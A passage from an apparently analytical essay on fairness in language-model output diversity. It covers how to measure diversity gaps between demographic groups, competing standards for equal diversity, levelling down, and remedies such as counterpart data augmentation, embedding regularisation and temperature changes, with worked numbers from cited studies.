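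A model can also cause representational harm without uniformity, since it could insult a group in many different ways. Blum notes that some demeaning images, such as Mickey Rooney's caricature of an Asian man in *Breakfast at Tiffany's*, are not stereotypes, because they attribute no particular trait to the group. History also matters, so one set of stories may be much more harmful than another that is equally uniform. Blum points out that *The Passion of the Christ* portrays both Romans and Jews badly, but only its images of Jews repeat ones that have led to persecution.

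### Which differences matter

The third premise refers to important differences, and someone has to decide which ones are important. Rios-Sialer argues that diversity means nothing until the people concerned have done so. In his framework, they choose a set of "structures", which are features that a text can have to a greater or lesser degree. Each structure i gives a text y a score αᵢ(y) between 0 and 1. The average score over everything the model might write in response to a prompt is the model's default, written ⟨αᵢ⟩. With n structures, a text's deviance is its typical distance from those defaults:

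√[(1/n) Σ (αᵢ(y) − ⟨αᵢ⟩)²].

If the average deviance is close to zero, the texts are nearly all alike in the chosen respects, however much they differ in others.

His experiment with love stories about a nurse used four structures: whether a story had a male nurse, a female nurse, a different-sex couple or a same-sex couple. Three language models scored about 200 stories for each opening.

| Opening | Male nurse | Female nurse | Different-sex couple | Same-sex couple | Average deviance |
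|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.017 | 0.726 | 0.990 | 0.000 | 0.319 |
| "the nurse and her partner" | 0.007 | 0.992 | 0.992 | 0.007 | 0.035 |
| "the nurse and his partner" | 0.867 | 0.116 | 0.683 | 0.199 | 0.622 |

Rios-Sialer also proposes calculating the effective number of structures in use, by dividing the four averages by their total and taking the exponential of the entropy of the resulting shares. This number is about 2.1 for stories with no opening and 3.1 for stories that continue from "his partner". It would be exactly 2 if every story were about a woman and her husband, so the stories with no opening are nearly uniform in these respects. They could still be set in different hospitals and use quite different words.

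Rios-Sialer doesn't think that all homogenisation is bad. For example, nobody wants a model's outputs to vary in how toxic they are. He also acknowledges that the choice of structures always reflects someone's opinions, that it is unclear who should make it, and that some minorities prefer not to be visible because obscurity protects them. A developer could choose features on which its own model does well. The framework usefully makes such choices explicit, but it cannot show that a lack of variety in the chosen features wrongs anyone.

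### Whether a distinct-n gap could be enough

Distinct-n depends on how often words repeat, regardless of which words they are. Swapping "brave" and "lazy" throughout a pool of stories would leave the pool's score unchanged. The score therefore cannot distinguish flattering stories from demeaning ones, as Blodgett's definition requires, or show that a text treats some trait as typical of a group, as Corvi and colleagues' definition requires. A distinct-n gap alone also cannot show a misleading generalisation, which Blum's account requires, or a change in someone's mind, which Chien and Danks's account requires.

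Other measures besides distinct-n have this problem. *Taxonomizing and Measuring Representational Harms* (2022) compares several ways of measuring fairness in image tagging against four types of representational harm. It finds no one-to-one match between measurements and harms, and concludes that no single measurement can be definitive.

Rios-Sialer's framework leaves the most room for a distinct-n gap, because every n-gram can be treated as a structure under it. But anyone using it this way would have to explain why all those differences matter. Distinct-n gives a new preposition as much weight as a new occupation, and few people would choose to measure a group's portrayal that way. A community that cared about the range of words in stories about it might have a reason to use the measure. The gap would then show a loss of something the community values, but calling that loss a wrong would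 still require the rest of the constitutive argument.

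## What equal diversity would require

Suppose a developer finds a diversity gap between two groups and has good reason to think it does harm. The developer could easily close the gap by making the chatbot answer everyone with "I don't know", since neither group's replies would then vary. The developer needs a standard that rules this out, and the possible standards lead to different verdicts even in simple cases.

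### Four standards, one update

Binns (2017) asks whether fairness means giving everyone an equal chance of a benefit or minimising harm to the least advantaged. The same choice arises for diversity. Let D_A and D_B be two groups' diversity scores, calculated on pools of equal size with a measure that reflects content as well as wording. A developer could require any of the following.

1. Equal scores: D_A and D_B differ by no more than a small tolerance. This is parity.
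2. Equal distance from a human reference: if H_A and H_B are the scores of replies that people wrote to the same messages, then H_A − D_A equals H_B − D_B.
3. A minimum for every group: D_A and D_B are both at least m.
4. Variety matched to the request: for each type of request, both scores fall within a range that suits it.

Suppose an update lowers a chatbot's diversity scores from 0.60 for group A and 0.50 for group B to 0.40 for both. Human replies score 0.65 for group A and 0.55 for group B, and the minimum acceptable score is 0.45. Gift ideas should score at least 0.55, and answers about drug doses should score at most 0.40.

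| Standard | Before (0.60 and 0.50) | After (0.40 and 0.40) | Verdict on the update |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal scores | Gap of 0.10 | No gap | Better |
| Equal distance from people | 0.05 and 0.05 below | 0.25 and 0.15 below | Worse |
| Minimum of 0.45 | Both pass | Both fail | Worse |
| Matched to request: gift ideas | A passes, B is 0.05 short | Both are 0.15 short | Worse |
| Matched to request: drug doses | Both too varied | Both pass | Better |

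The result of a comparison with human replies depends heavily on how diverse those replies are. If human replies had scored 0.50 for both groups, group A's score would have started 0.10 above the human score and group B's would have matched it. After the update, both would be 0.10 below. Their distances from the human score would be equal, so the update would count as an improvement, even though A would be no closer to that score and B would be further away.

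Human replies can also be unfair. If people give women duller answers than men, a chatbot that keeps an equal distance from human replies for both groups will do the same. Okanović, Hoefler and Plečko (2026) similarly argue in *Causally Fair Generation with Large Language Models* that a model matching the real population perfectly would reproduce its disparities.

A minimum score prevents the developer from passing the test by making everyone's replies dull, but someone has to choose it. Distinct-n has no natural threshold, and because it falls as the pool of replies grows, any minimum would apply only to pools of one size. Ideally, the minimum would be based on an experiment that found the score at which users start to lose interest. A minimum also permits large gaps between groups. For example, scores of 0.90 and 0.46 would both pass any minimum of 0.46 or lower.

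Matching variety to the request best fits the evidence that varied replies help with some tasks and not others. *Task-Dependent Evaluation of LLM Output Homogenization* (2025) takes this approach, judging whether outputs are too alike by the type of task. This standard also takes the most work to apply, because each type of request needs its own range of variety. Some ranges need both a lower and an upper limit. Dhingra notes that recommendations should suit a user's tastes, but that following them too closely creates a filter bubble, in which the user never sees anything new.

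### Levelling down

For gift ideas, the update levels down, which means it makes the groups more equal by making the better-off group worse off without helping the other, and in this case the worse-off group loses too. In *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning* (2023), Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell argue that many fairness measures in machine learning lead to levelling down because they reward a smaller gap however the developer achieves it.

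They use cancer screening to illustrate the problem. Suppose a program finds 90 per cent of cancers in one group of patients and 80 per cent in another. If the developer cannot improve the second figure, they can still make the rates equal by having the program ignore some of the cancers it finds in the first group. This does not help the second group, and some patients in the first group may die.

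The case against strict parity is that such a change benefits no one, so it is hard to see how it is better in any respect. A strict egalitarian can answer that equality is valuable in itself, so the change is better in that one respect. Pluralist egalitarians value equality alongside other things, such as people's welfare. They can agree that the change is better in one respect and still reject it because the loss of welfare matters more. The pluralist reply is more plausible for cancer screening, but it does not support parity as a rule to follow regardless of what is lost.

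Some egalitarians object less to unequal outcomes than to how they came about. If a developer spent months improving replies to men and no time on replies to women, women could reasonably complain of neglect even if their replies were good enough. Making the men's replies worse would not answer that complaint, because the developer would still have done nothing for women.

The egalitarian reply is stronger when the gap concerns how a model portrays people. A user who gets boring gift ideas is no better off when other users get them too. But if uniform stories harm a group partly by showing its members as a type while another group's members appear as individuals, then making all the stories uniform would remove that contrast. It would also hide the variety within every group, which Blum considers a fault in itself.

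When variety is a fault, reducing it for both groups is not levelling down. For example, Zhong and colleagues propose a majority vote for questions with one right answer.

Mittelstadt and his co-authors would replace parity with "minimum rate constraints", which set a level that every group must reach. If a cancer-screening program has to find at least 85 per cent of cancers in each group, the developer can only comply by improving the results for any group below that level. They also find that fairness researchers rarely measure or report what they would need to justify levelling down. For response diversity, reporting this would mean publishing each group's scores before and after a remedy, as well as the gap between them.

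### Two remedies from 2020

In the final version of the study that introduced the diversity test, Liu and colleagues also tried to remove the bias they had found, but they applied their remedies only to the generative model. For a retrieval model, they suggest deleting biased replies from the store. That would work for insults, but a diversity gap does not come from any single bad reply, and deleting replies leaves fewer to choose from.

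The first remedy, counterpart data augmentation, copies each training conversation that contains a word from the gender or race list and swaps the word for its counterpart in the copy. This increased the training set from about 2.58 million to 4.20 million exchanges. If the original data pair "she" with insults more often than "he", the enlarged data should pair both words with insults about equally often.

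The other remedy, word embedding regularisation, changes the training itself. The model has an embedding for each word, and the remedy pulls the embeddings of paired words together. Training minimises

L_reg = L_ori + k Σ ‖e_w − e_w′‖,

where L_ori is the original loss, e_w and e_w′ are the embeddings of a word and its counterpart, and the sum runs over all pairs in the list. Liu and colleagues set k to 0.5. If the embedding of "he" were (1, 2) and that of "she" were (4, 6), the distance between them would be 5, and the pair would add 2.5 to the loss. The model can reduce this penalty by making the two embeddings more alike.

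The table shows the percentage of replies of each kind, with the male version of the messages first.

| | Original model | Augmentation | Regularisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offensive | 36.763 / 40.098 | 35.815 / 37.346 | 22.98 / 22.98 |
| Positive | 2.616 / 2.526 | 1.885 / 1.695 | 1.821 / 1.821 |
| Negative | 0.714 / 1.149 | 0.644 / 0.634 | 0.084 / 0.084 |

Augmentation cut the gap in offensive replies from 3.3 to 1.5 percentage points, but the remaining gap was statistically significant, and the gap in positive replies doubled. Regularisation made the male and female figures identical on every measure in the results table, including career and family words.

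That table has no row for diversity. If "he" and "she" have the same embedding, the model receives the same input for both versions of a message and gives the same reply, as the identical figures suggest it did. Identical pools of replies have the same distinct-n score, so by the test of equal scores, regularisation almost certainly removed the gender gap in diversity.

Because the row is missing, readers cannot tell how varied the replies were after the remedy. Liu and colleagues warn that, with enough training, the regularised model tends to give similar replies to both genders or races, "which may degrade the diversity of the generated responses". But the model could give similar replies to the two versions of each message and still answer 300,000 different messages in 300,000 different ways. Variety within a pool falls only if different messages start to get the same reply, which could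 happen when two messages differ only in a listed word, such as "my mother called" and "my father called".

The other measures suggest that the replies may have become blander. Strongly positive and strongly negative replies both became rarer, and career and family words fell by more than 85 per cent under both remedies. A model can also lose information it needs. For example, the list pairs "husband" with "wife", but a good reply to someone who says their wife is pregnant would be strange if they had said "husband" instead.

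Offensive replies fell for both groups, from 37 and 40 per cent to 23. The remedy may therefore have levelled up politeness while levelling down variety, but nobody can check the effect on variety without the scores.

### Raising the temperature

A developer who wants more varied text might first try raising the temperature, which makes word choice more random. If a model gives word i the probability pᵢ at temperature 1, then at temperature T the probability is

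pᵢ^(1/T) / Σ pⱼ^(1/T).

At T = 2, each probability becomes its square root before rescaling, so rare words become more likely and common ones less likely. In principle, this could narrow a gap between groups by making the less diverse group's stories more varied. In the earlier example, two groups' stories draw on three themes, and one theme dominates in the first group. If temperature acted directly on themes, setting it to 2 would reduce the chance that two stories share a theme from 54 to 39 per cent for the first group, and from 35 to 34 per cent for the second. The gap would shrink from about 20 points to 5.

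But temperature acts on one word at a time. If a model is 99 per cent certain of the word that leads a story towards hardship, raising the temperature to 1.5 only lowers that to about 95.5 per cent. *B-score* (2025) similarly reports that GPT-4o, when asked for a random digit at a temperature of 1.5, still chose 7 about 40 per cent of the time, compared with the 10 per cent expected from an even choice. Showing the model its own earlier answers worked better than raising the temperature.

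Lee (2025), in *Examining the Robustness of Homogeneity Bias to Hyperparameter Adjustments in GPT-4*, directly tested how temperature affects homogeneity bias. He showed GPT-4o mini 60 computer-generated faces of Black and White men and women and asked for a 50-word story about the person in each one. He collected 50 stories per face at every setting. The table shows, in standard deviations of similarity, how much more alike the stories about Black people were than those about White people, and the stories about women than those about men.

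| Temperature | Race gap | Gender gap |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.33 | 0.35 |
| 0.5 | 0.30 | 0.36 |
| 1 (default) | 0.25 | 0.43 |
| 1.5 | 0.052 | 0.47 |
| 2 | −0.057 | 0.26 |

Raising the temperature from 1 to 1.5 removed most of the race gap but slightly widened the gender gap. At 2, the race gap reversed and the gender gap narrowed, but the stories about all four groups became more alike again. Lee does not explain why. The text may have been breaking down, since models often write nonsense at that setting, and the program that compares the stories may score different pieces of nonsense as similar.

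The two smallest race gaps may be due to chance. They are about 29 and 30 reported standard errors from zero, but with 750 stories in each of the four groups, the correction described earlier for overlapping pairs means those standard errors could be up to 27 times too small. In the worst case, the two gaps are only about one corrected standard error from zero. The larger race gaps would still be distinguishable from chance after the correction.

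Raising the temperature therefore did little to reduce the gender gap but narrowed the racial gap considerably, at least with this model and this kind of story. Between temperatures 0 and 1.5, stories about all four groups became more varied, but the gender gap grew. This brings every group closer to a minimum level of diversity while moving the gender scores further from equality.

The opposite happened with top p, a setting that limits the model to its most probable words. Lowering it from 0.8 to 0.2 reduced the race gap from 0.42 to 0.085 standard deviations. Lee's paper is inconsistent about how top p affected similarity overall, but a lower setting makes word choice more predictable, so the stories about both groups very probably became more alike, which would make this levelling down. Part of the reduction could also come from the unit, because the size of a standard deviation differs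 between settings.

### Which sources of a gap may stay

Two groups can also get different diversity scores because they ask for different things. Suppose a chatbot scores 0.70 on brainstorming and 0.30 on factual questions, whoever is asking. If three quarters of group A's requests are for brainstorming and the rest are factual, its average is 0.60. If group B's requests are split evenly, its average is 0.50. The chatbot treats both groups the same way when they make the same kind of request. Equalising the averages would mean giving group B needlessly varied answers to factual questions or giving group A fewer ideas.

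Okanović and colleagues offer a way to separate such sources. In their main example, an analyst asks a language model for stories about job applicants of a given sex and age, including each applicant's education, employment and salary. Sex may affect the salary directly, or indirectly through education and employment. There may also be a spurious difference, for example because the women in the data are older and age affects pay. With suitable signs, the total gap is the sum of the three:

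total = direct + indirect + spurious.

The analyst chooses which parts to remove and which to keep. Okanović and colleagues borrow the legal term "business necessity" for a factor that a decision-maker may use even though it produces a disparity. The analyst might, for instance, let sex affect salary through education but not in any other way.

The method fits a statistical model to population data, adjusts the data to remove the unwanted effects, and draws an education, a job and a salary for each character. The language model then has to write a story with those facts rather than choose them itself.

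In an artificial population with known effects, the gap between women and men in the chance of earning less than $50,000 was 9.27 percentage points. The gap in the stories averaged 4.15 points across four language models when the method exempted the paths through education and was meant to remove everything else. The target was not zero, because the effects through education were allowed to remain, but we can't tell from this average how much of the remaining gap comes from education and how much from effects the method failed to remove.

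The method also controls only the facts the analyst lists. It could give characters in every group equally varied jobs, and the language model could still turn each job into the same story of hardship. Okanović and colleagues acknowledge that removing the chosen effects does not guarantee text without stereotypes.

The same reasoning can apply to a diversity gap. Let V(r, g) be the diversity score when a chatbot answers the requests that group r usually sends, but the user appears to belong to group g. Then

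V(A, A) − V(B, B) = [V(A, A) − V(B, A)] + [V(B, A) − V(B, B)].

The first bracket is the part of the gap that comes from the requests, and the second is the part that comes from the group signal alone. If V(A, A) is 0.60, V(B, A) is 0.53 and V(B, B) is 0.50, the requests account for 0.07 of the gap and the signal for 0.03. The signal's share is harder to defend, because it means the chatbot gives group B less varied replies to the same requests. If the gap from the requests is acceptable, the developer should raise B's score to 0.53 and leave A's unchanged.

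Whether the remaining difference is acceptable depends on its source. A difference in topic seems acceptable when users chose the topics, as when one group asks for more help with homework. It is much harder to accept when the model introduced them, as when ChatGPT wrote about hardship far more often for African Americans than for White Americans. Users' choices can also reflect past treatment. If women stopped asking a chatbot for ideas because it had given them poor ones, exempting differences in topic would excuse the original fault.

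Reply length works in much the same way. If one group asks for shorter replies, its members wanted the difference, and comparing pools of equal size removes most of its effect on the score. If the chatbot gives one group longer or shorter replies without being asked, the difference is part of how it treats that group.

Dialect is the hardest case because it is both a feature of the request and a sign of who is writing. A chatbot that adopts a user's spelling may score differently on distinct-n without serving anyone worse. But dialect also caused Amazon's Rufus to respond to questions that lacked the verb "to be" by searching for other products. Exempting every effect of dialect would excuse that failure. A developer could let dialect affect the style of a reply but not whether it answers the question. Okanović and colleagues say that such exemptions call for expert knowledge and attention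 to the groups affected, and in this case speakers of the dialect are best placed to judge.
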